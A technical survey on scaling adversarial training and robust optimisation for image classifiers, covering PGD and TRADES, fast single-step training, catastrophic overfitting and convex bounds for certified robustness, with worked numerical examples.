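# Scaling adversarial training and robust optimisation to larger datasets and networks

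## The min-max problem and why it is hard

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to stay correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. An attacker who can compute how an ordinary image classifier's output depends on each pixel can usually create an adversarial example, a picture with changes too faint for a person to notice that the classifier puts in the wrong class. Adversarial training borrows from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up under every value uncertain data might take. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the data, while adversarial training minimises the average loss after an adversary has altered each input to raise the loss as much as possible within set limits.

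Researchers have had workable adversarial training methods for small images since about 2017. Scaling them to large networks and datasets has been much harder, mostly because of the structure of the optimisation problem.

### The threat model and the objective

The threat model is the set of changes that the adversary may make to an input. Nearly all work on images uses a norm ball, which contains every change δ whose size in a stated norm is at most ε. In the l-infinity norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets the adversary change every pixel value at once by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The l2 norm measures Euclidean length, so a large change to a few pixels limits how much the others can change.

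These balls are a crude approximation of the changes that a person would not notice. Shifting a photograph two pixels to the left leaves it looking the same but usually moves it far outside the l-infinity ball, so a network that is robust within that ball may have no protection against the shift.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in the form that the field has used since:

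$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an input with correct label y, 𝒟 is the data distribution, S is the threat model and L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. In practice the expectation becomes an average over the training set. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change to one example that gives a fixed network the highest loss, which is what an attacker does. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that highest loss. Together they form a min-max problem, also called a saddle-point problem. This formulation is appealing because if the inner maximum is small for an example, no change in S can fool the network on it, even one found by a future attack.

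### Where the formulation comes from

Mądry and colleagues trace min-max formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The more direct ancestor is robust optimisation. According to Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012), the field began with a 1973 paper by Soyster, was ignored for over two decades and revived around 1997. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski laid its foundations in *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998), which specifies a set in which a problem's uncertain data must lie and minimises the worst value of the objective over that set. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski later gathered the theory into a book, *Robust Optimization* (2009).

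Their motivating example was a truss, a frame of thin bars, designed to give as little as possible under one intended load. The optimal design had a compliance (a measure of how far it gives) of 1, but a stray force a tenth the size of the intended load raised the compliance more than 3,000-fold. Optimising against an ellipsoid of possible loads produced a truss with compliance 1.0024 under the intended load and 1.003 under the worst small one. The original truss closely resembles an image classifier that fails on a faint perturbation, but the two cases differ in how much performance is lost by adding robustness. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) made 90 standard linear programs robust and found that the solutions lost almost nothing in optimality. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that networks trained for provable robustness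 generally do far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also insisted that the robust problem be computationally tractable. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) stresses that the robust version of a tractable problem may be intractable. The robust version of a linear program is tractable whenever its uncertainty set is, but Nemirovski calls tractability a "rare commodity" for richer classes of convex problem. Neural networks fall outside even these classes because their loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation.

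### The linear classifier, where the inner problem is easy

For a linear classifier the inner maximisation takes one line of algebra. Let the score be w·x + b and the label y be +1 or −1, so that the margin y(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the classifier is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and each coordinate contributes separately. The adversary does the most damage by pushing every coordinate the full distance ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, which takes off ε|wᵢ| for coordinate i. Summed up:

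$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x+b) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A linear classifier with w = (3, −2, 1) and b = −1 has a clean margin of 1.8 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.9 on the input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) with label +1. With ε = 0.1, the worst input is (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), whose margin is 0.3. This matches the formula, which gives 0.9 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 because ‖w‖₁ = 6. The worst-case margin reaches zero at ε = 0.15, and for any larger ε the adversary can make the classifier mislabel x.

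The formula also accounts for much of the harm done by invisible changes to images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, ‖w‖₁ is about 31, and ε = 8/255 reduces the margin by nearly 1. For other balls of radius ε, the reduction is ε times the dual norm of the weights, which for an l2 ball is the l2 norm.

Any loss that falls as the margin rises is therefore highest at the reduced margin, so the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation with an l1 term inside the loss. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, credit Goodfellow and colleagues with making this connection in an early paper on adversarial examples, though specialists in robust optimisation already knew it.

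Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a support vector machine with a penalty on the size of its weights exactly solves a robust problem. The adversary in that problem has a single budget to spread over the whole training set, whereas the adversary of Mądry and colleagues has a separate budget of ε for each example. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) shows the two formulas side by side. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) collects similar equivalences for least squares with l1 and l2 penalties. For linear models, then, robust training takes about as much computation as ordinary regularisation.

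### Why a ReLU network has no such formula

A ReLU network alternates linear layers with units that compute max(0, z). The linear formula still holds in the first layer, where the input to each unit can differ from its clean value by up to ε times the l1 norm of that unit's weights. It fails in later layers because all units share one perturbation, so a change that pushes one unit to its maximum may hold another at zero. Which units are nonzero also depends on the perturbation, so the weights that affect the output change with it.

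A toy network shows how attacks and bounds can both miss the true maximum loss. The adversary chooses a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is max(0, δ) + 2·max(0, −δ). The graph is a lopsided V, with value 1 at the right end and 2 at the left, so the true maximum is 2. An attack that starts at any positive δ and follows the gradient climbs to the right end and returns 1. The simplest upper bound replaces each unit with its largest value, 1, which gives 1 + 2·1 = 3. No δ attains this bound, because the two units are never positive at the same time.

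Restarting the attack from a few random points would solve this case, but in a real network the graph has far more pieces. Fixing which units are on makes the network linear on the corresponding piece, and a linear program can then find the best δ there. Only units whose input can take either sign within the allowed set (unstable ReLUs) add pieces, but n of them can create up to 2ⁿ pieces.

### What NP-hardness implies and what it leaves open

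Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no method avoids the enumeration in general, by showing that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their verification problem is to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, and robustness questions have this form.

The proof reduces 3-SAT to a question about a network's output. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Nobody knows a fast method that always works. Katz and colleagues give each variable an input between 0 and 1. For each clause the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if any term is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The sum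 over n clauses equals n exactly when all of them hold, and additional ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof, and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. They also noted that it takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

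These are worst-case results, meaning that unless P = NP, no algorithm can verify every ReLU network in time polynomial in its size. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, because their solver could ignore many of the units during the search. But those networks are tiny by image-classification standards, and Kaulen and colleagues still describe hard verification tasks as often infeasible within reasonable compute budgets.

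Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also showed that enumerating the linear pieces is essentially optimal, assuming a standard conjecture about how long satisfiability problems take. For a network with ℓ layers, at most n units in each hidden layer and d inputs, the enumeration time grows roughly as n to the power (ℓ−1)d, which is infeasible when d is 3,072.

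*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) constructs networks with coefficients between −1 and 1 that remain hard to verify exactly when Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/2048 is added to every weight and bias, assuming that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems. Under that assumption, the difficulty does not always depend on precisely aligned weights that a little noise would disrupt. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and there seems to be no theorem that settles the question either way.

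Proving robustness is easier than finding the exact maximum, because a quick, pessimistic bound that leaves the margin positive is enough to show that an example is safe. The trainer also chooses the weights, so training can favour networks on which quick bounds are good enough.

### Bounds from below and from above

Since the exact inner maximum is out of reach, every practical method replaces it with something computable, and the replacement errs in a known direction:

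$$\text{loss found by an attack} \;\le\; \text{true inner maximum} \;\le\; \text{loss from a sound bound}$$

An attack finds a specific perturbation, so the loss at that perturbation is a lower bound on the true maximum. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within the ball of allowed perturbations. Adversarial training in the narrow sense means training on the perturbations an attack finds. Its weakness is that the weights may adapt to that attack but remain vulnerable to worse perturbations it misses.

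A sound bound, or relaxation, replaces the set of outputs that perturbations can reach with a larger, simpler set that contains it, such as a box or a convex polytope, and takes the worst point in that set. Training on this bound is called certified training. Lowering the bound also limits the true worst case, but a loose bound trains the network against outputs that no allowed perturbation can produce. The approximation error is the distance between the true maximum and either substitute, and in the toy network it was 1 on each side.

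The same split appears in reported results. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, today often AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust to every perturbation in the threat model. Complete verifiers can decide every case, given enough time. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack makes it misclassify 35 of those, and a verifier proves 40 of the remaining 55 robust, then clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 55% and certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, because the attack failed to break the other 15 images and the verifier failed to prove them robust. For a fixed network, better attacks and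 verifiers can only narrow this range, by lowering the empirical figure and raising the certified one.

### Benchmarks, and where size enters

Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take these images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image. CIFAR-10 experiments very often use WideResNets, which are residual networks with extra channels in each layer. The blocks of a residual network add their input back to their output. The common WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, ten times the base width and about 36 million weights.

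Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. But a larger network needs more computation for each training step, and the inner problem multiplies that computation. An attack with ten gradient steps adds ten forward and backward passes to the one that ordinary training needs, and some bounds need far more computation. Size can also increase the approximation error, because looseness from one layer feeds into the next and a larger network has more units that may be unstable. Finally, a network can have a worst-case loss near zero on its training images and still fail under attack on new ones, so a larger network may need many more examples before its robustness carries over to new images.

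## Training against attacks, and making the attacks cheaper

Most adversarially trained networks are produced by PGD adversarial training, which replaces the inner maximisation with a fixed number of gradient steps and then updates the weights on the resulting perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues set out the version that later work copies, and much of the research since has tried to get the same robustness from fewer steps.

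### The training loop

For each minibatch of images, training in the l-infinity norm goes through these steps:

1. Give each image a random starting perturbation δ, with every entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move every entry of δ by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
3. Clip every entry of δ back to the interval between −ε and ε.
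4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images x + δ, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because a linear classifier's worst perturbation moves every coordinate the full allowed distance, and a network's loss is also roughly linear over a very small region. Clipping is the projection in "projected gradient descent", because it returns δ to the nearest point of the allowed set. For an l2 ball, the projection instead shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

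On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, they used 7 steps of size 2/255, which can move a pixel value by up to 14 levels, almost the full width of the 16-level interval that ε allows. They ran one attack per image on each pass through the data, since each image gets a new random start on the next pass. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack.

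They also examined how well PGD solves the inner problem. From 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images, the attack reached maxima that lay far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would find much higher maxima, though they acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. Longer searches found somewhat more damaging perturbations. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 50.0% under a 7-step attack to 45.8% under a 20-step attack, and the MNIST network's fell from 93.2% under a single 40-step attack to 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts.

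### Danskin's theorem and its limits

The last step of the loop treats δ as a constant, although δ came from an attack on the current weights and would change with them. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the shortcut. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over the allowed set S. Suppose that S is compact, as a norm ball is, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

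$$\varphi'(\theta; h) \;=\; \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \; h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where S*(θ) is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If a single perturbation δ* attains it, φ is differentiable and its gradient is simply the gradient of g at δ*.

A small change in the weights alters the maximum loss by changing the loss at δ* and by moving the maximiser. Moving the maximiser has no first-order effect because δ* already maximises the loss, so the gradient calculation can leave it out. So in practice, backpropagation does not have to run through the K attack steps.

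ReLU networks break the theorem's conditions because their units have kinks, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. Ties between perturbations are a bigger problem. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. This can fail when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Take g = δθ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ attains the maximum, and the gradient at δ = 1 is 1, but no step away from 0 lowers |θ|. Their proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but at a kink it can rise in the opposite direction too. Exact ties may be rare, but they also found distant maxima with nearly equal losses, and a weight update that lowers one of these can leave another as the maximum.

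PGD may also stop at a local maximum that is not the worst perturbation. Suppose one weight θ controls both slopes of the toy network's lopsided V, so the loss is θ·max(0, δ) + (3 − θ)·max(0, −δ). At θ = 1 this is the original V, and an attack that starts at a positive δ returns the lower, right-hand end, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. The update therefore lowers θ, say to 0.9, which raises the true maximum from 2 to 2.1. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the update makes progress against an adversary confined to that region, though this leaves the rest of the ball unprotected.

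Their remaining argument is empirical, that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout their runs. But the loss would also have fallen if the attack had become worse at finding the maximum.

### TRADES

PGD training computes the loss on perturbed images only. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any change that a perturbation makes to the network's output:

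$$L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p·log(p/q) over the classes and is zero only when the two lists are identical. The inner attack maximises this divergence instead of the cross-entropy.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class probability 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The PGD training loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. The TRADES loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11, for the clean image, plus β times a divergence of 0.23 between the two predictions. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used β = 5 on CIFAR-10. With that value, the TRADES loss in this example is 1.24, nearly all of it from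 the divergence term.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, place TRADES in a family of losses that equal the clean loss plus β times some measure of the perturbation's harm. If the measure is the rise in cross-entropy, β = 0 gives ordinary training, β = 1 gives PGD training and β = 1/2 gives an equal mix. TRADES uses the divergence instead. Since the divergence does not involve the correct label, the penalty encourages the network to give the same answer throughout the ball, and only the clean loss pushes that answer towards the right one. A larger β generally increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

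### Counting the cost of an attack

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with a K-step attack takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 11 times for 10 steps, if each attack step counts as a full forward and backward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes only 9 times as much computation as a regular one.

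The two counts differ in how they treat the backward pass. In each layer, a backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's weights and another for its input, and each takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit of computation, an ordinary training step therefore takes 3 units. An attack step changes only the image, so it can skip the weight gradients and takes 2 units.

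Ten attack steps then take 20 units of compute. Plain PGD training adds 3 for the weight update, for a total of 23, or 7.7 times the 3 units of an ordinary step. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, which needs one more forward pass (1 unit) for the clean output that the attack compares against. Its weight update takes 6 units instead of 3 because it processes both the clean and the attacked image. The total is 27 units, or 9 times an ordinary step.

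These figures count arithmetic operations, and a program gets the saving only if it skips the weight gradients during the attack. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed an epoch (one pass through the training set) at 13.1 seconds with a single forward and backward pass per batch, and at 104.9 seconds with a 7-step attack. The ratio is 8.0, which matches K + 1 and is well above the 5.7 expected when the attack steps skip the weight gradients. Their code apparently computed those gradients at every attack step and discarded them.

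### Reusing gradients across replayed batches

Shafahi and colleagues avoided separate passes for the attack by taking its gradients from passes that training needs anyway. The backward pass that computes the weight gradients already carries a gradient down to the first layer, and extending it to the pixels takes little extra computation. Their "free" method uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

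One update of the perturbation makes a weak attack, so the method trains on the same minibatch m times in a row and lets δ build up across the replays. The next minibatch starts from the final δ. To keep the number of weight updates constant, the method makes only 1/m as many passes through the data. Each perturbation is slightly out of date because its gradient comes from before the latest weight update, a case Danskin's theorem does not cover. The method relies on the weights changing little between replays.

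Free training worked well by the standards of 2019. On CIFAR-10, with a wide residual network and m = 8, it took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack with ten restarts was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for PGD training, though its clean accuracy was about one point lower. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, it beat PGD training on both clean and attacked images. Free training also produced an ImageNet classifier in about two days on four GPUs, where earlier teams had used 53 and 128.

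Increasing the number of replays, m, from 2 to 10 raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 33.9% to 46.3%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.5% to 83.9%. Some of that drop may come from the replays themselves, since Shafahi and colleagues found that heavy replay lowers accuracy even in training without attacks.

### A single step from a random start

The attack that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), predates PGD. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in 2014. It starts at the clean image and takes one signed gradient step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues had tried training on it at ε = 8/255 and found it useless. Their wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. It classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, on which it scored 90.3%. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the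 network had apparently learnt to infer the label from the perturbation, an effect called label leaking.

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training succeeded mainly because its perturbations do not start from zero. They started FGSM from a uniformly random perturbation, took one step and clipped the result. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 under a strong attack of 50 steps and ten restarts. All results are for the same 18-layer residual network on a single consumer GPU.

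| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

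The step of 16/255, which failed, equals 2ε and so pushes every entry of δ to the edge of the ball, wherever it started. With a step of ε, an entry reaches the edge only if it started on the side it moves towards, which is true of about half of them. With a step of 1.25ε, about five in eight reach the edge. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training perturbations have to cover the inside of the ball as well as its corners.

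"Fast is better than free" describes single-step training as being as effective as PGD training, but in its own table PGD is 4.6 points ahead on the same network. Single-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of that gap comes from a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cuts the number of epochs from 205 to 10 or 15. With the same improvements, PGD training took 17.5 minutes, so using a single step made training only 2.8 times faster. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, single-step training took 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for free training.

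On MNIST, Wong and colleagues checked the result with exact verification, which does not depend on any attack. At ε = 0.1, small networks had a certified accuracy of 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. So single-step training can produce real robustness, at least in networks small enough to verify.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.0% are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses partway through training while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. *SORA* (2026) describes the collapse as taking a few epochs, while FGSM accuracy rises rapidly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robust accuracy on test images that also affects multi-step training.

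Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse batch by batch. He trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, and all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In the run he plots, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and most of the drop occurred over 75 batches. In his paired measurements, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% across the 100 batches that contained the collapse. Images with the smallest margins lost their robustness first, and a second training run reproduced much of the same order.

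The usual explanation is that the loss stops being close to linear across the ε-ball, so one signed step no longer finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues noted that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbation as PGD. For larger ε, training itself can make the loss nonlinear. Let t be the distance travelled along the attack direction as a fraction of ε, and suppose the loss is 0.1 + 4t(1 − t). At t = 0 the slope is upward, so FGSM jumps to t = 1, where the loss is back at 0.1. An attack with steps of a quarter climbs to t = 0.5 and stops there with a loss of 1.1. The network therefore looks robust to FGSM, although a perturbation half as large breaks it. Once the loss has this shape, FGSM's perturbations no longer raise it, so the network is in effect training on clean data.

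Pan's measurements agree with this. He computed the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse.

Other researchers describe what the network learns instead of robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger, with the single-step perturbation as the trigger. This would fit the label leaking in Mądry and colleagues' networks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features* reports that the collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share. Either account is compatible with the failure of linearity.

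To study why training does not repair the damage, Pan kept a running average of the weights and moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% along this path, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level and ended no better than it began. He infers that the gradient of the training loss hardly resists the drift, and that the collapsed network is no better even on the training loss. This is some evidence against the idea that the network collapses because doing so lowers its loss. But the path compares averaged and current weights at a single moment, and averaging alone often lowers the loss, which could hide a gain from the collapse. Pan also acknowledges that his theoretical argument is informal.

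### Catching the collapse during training

Clean accuracy, single-step accuracy and training loss, the quantities a training loop normally logs, all look healthy while the network collapses. Accuracy under a short PGD attack can also be misleading. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as the network collapsed.

During training, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy on a small batch of training images attacked with PGD, and stopped when it dropped. This recovered 38.9% robust accuracy from the run whose attack started at the clean image, and 40.4% from the run with the oversized step. Both networks reached only about 71% clean accuracy because their training ended early.

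Pan ran a 10-step attack on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, robust accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points. He set the alarm to trigger at a drop of 8 points. By the unit count above, the check adds about 8% to the compute needed for an epoch of single-step training on 49,000 images.

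The cosine between the training attack and PGD gives an earlier signal. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse, so a trainer would have to measure it about every 50 batches to benefit. Another early sign, reported in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), is that shortly before the collapse the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it.

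None of these checks is complete. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under the 10-step attack stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared.

### What the remedies cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) addressed the breakdown of linearity directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the cosine between the loss gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. If the loss is linear over the ball, the two gradients agree and the penalty is zero. However, training on the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which adds backward passes that each take more computation than usual.

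In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured the training time of more than twenty methods. They used each method to train 18-layer residual networks for 100 epochs, with three random seeds, the same training settings and no additional data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation over seeds, and training time. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images.

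| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 min | 19.8 ± 0.2% | 7.9 h |
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 min | 14.9 ± 3.8% | 2.3 h |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 min | 16.3 ± 0.7% | 2.3 h |
| Free training | 44.3 ± 0.2% | 33 min | 13.5 ± 0.1% | 2.3 h |
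| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 min | 18.8 ± 0.1% | 2.3 h |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 min | 17.9 ± 0.2% | 10.0 h |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 ± 0.1% | 44 min | 19.6 ± 0.1% | 3.1 h |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 min | 19.9 ± 0.1% | 3.2 h |

On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than the PGD training it is meant to replace and produced a less robust network. N-FGSM does about as well as GradAlign without adding training time. It starts from larger random noise than Wong and colleagues used and does not clip the result.

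The random start that seemed to solve the problem in 2020 is unreliable, with CIFAR-10 results varying by 5 points between seeds. Wong and colleagues trained for far fewer epochs and had warned that the number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule affect the risk of collapse.

The table also makes unstable methods look better than they are. Pan and Yao score the saved version of each network that did best on held-out images, so a run that collapses can still get a respectable score from a version saved before the collapse. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10, although all three of Pan's runs under the same settings collapsed by epoch 21.

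FGSM-PGI and LIET come within a point of PGD in well under half the time. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations stored earlier in training, which raises peak memory on Tiny-ImageNet from under 5 GB to 18.6 GB. LIET removes information about the label from the perturbations. Pan is an author of both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent rerun would be useful.

Some fixes that add little computation do not carry over to harder data. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* proposes a penalty based on images whose loss decreases when they are attacked, and reports negligible overhead. In the benchmark, the penalty ran as fast as N-FGSM and scored slightly lower than it on CIFAR-10, at 47.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which suggests that some of its runs collapsed.

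Pan's own remedy, from later in 2026, resets the weights to their running average when the 8-point alarm goes off, then continues training. The average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or five epochs, and it stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Pan applied the remedy to a single-step method with two added penalties for differences between its outputs on clean and attacked images. Training took 1.05 hours on CIFAR-10, against about 2 hours for PGD, and reached 50.5% under AutoAttack, level with PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet it reached 20.5%, slightly above PGD.

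The evidence for the reset itself is weaker than it appears from those averages. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, but by Pan's calculation, four clean runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The alarm went off in only one of those four runs and never on the other datasets. Timing mattered a great deal on the seed that needed the reset, where an alarm threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset an epoch later and led to 7.9%. The reset also failed to rescue plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

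Averaging the weights helps even when training is not at risk of collapse. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% and added about a minute of training time, but it lowered clean accuracy by three points. Several single-step methods beat PGD without averaging, but no method in the table beats PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10.

On small networks and small images, a single-step method that stays stable therefore reduces computation by a factor of two to three compared with PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues trained much larger CIFAR-10 networks with a 10-step attack, which they describe as common practice.

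## Bounding the worst case with a convex outer polytope

A network that survives every attack used in training may still fail under a perturbation those attacks missed. Wong and Kolter therefore computed a lower bound on the network's margin for each training image under all allowed perturbations, and trained the network to raise this bound instead of training it on attacks. If the bound is positive, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify that image.

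The method bounds the worst case by constructing a convex set that contains every output a perturbation can produce. Finding the worst point in that set requires solving a linear program, which would take too long for every image. The method instead bounds the program's optimal value, using a backward pass that closely resembles ordinary backpropagation.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

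Take a network whose input is a single number x, with clean value 0 and ε = 1, so the adversary can choose any x from −1 to 1. Two hidden units compute p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, x − 0.5). The margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its only rival, is

$$m(x) \;=\; 0.8 - \max(0,\,x) + \max(0,\,x-0.5)$$

When x is negative, both units are off and the margin is 0.8. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first unit is on, and the margin falls steadily to 0.3. Above 0.5, both units are on and their changes cancel, so the margin stays at 0.3. The true minimum is therefore 0.3, and the network is robust on this input.

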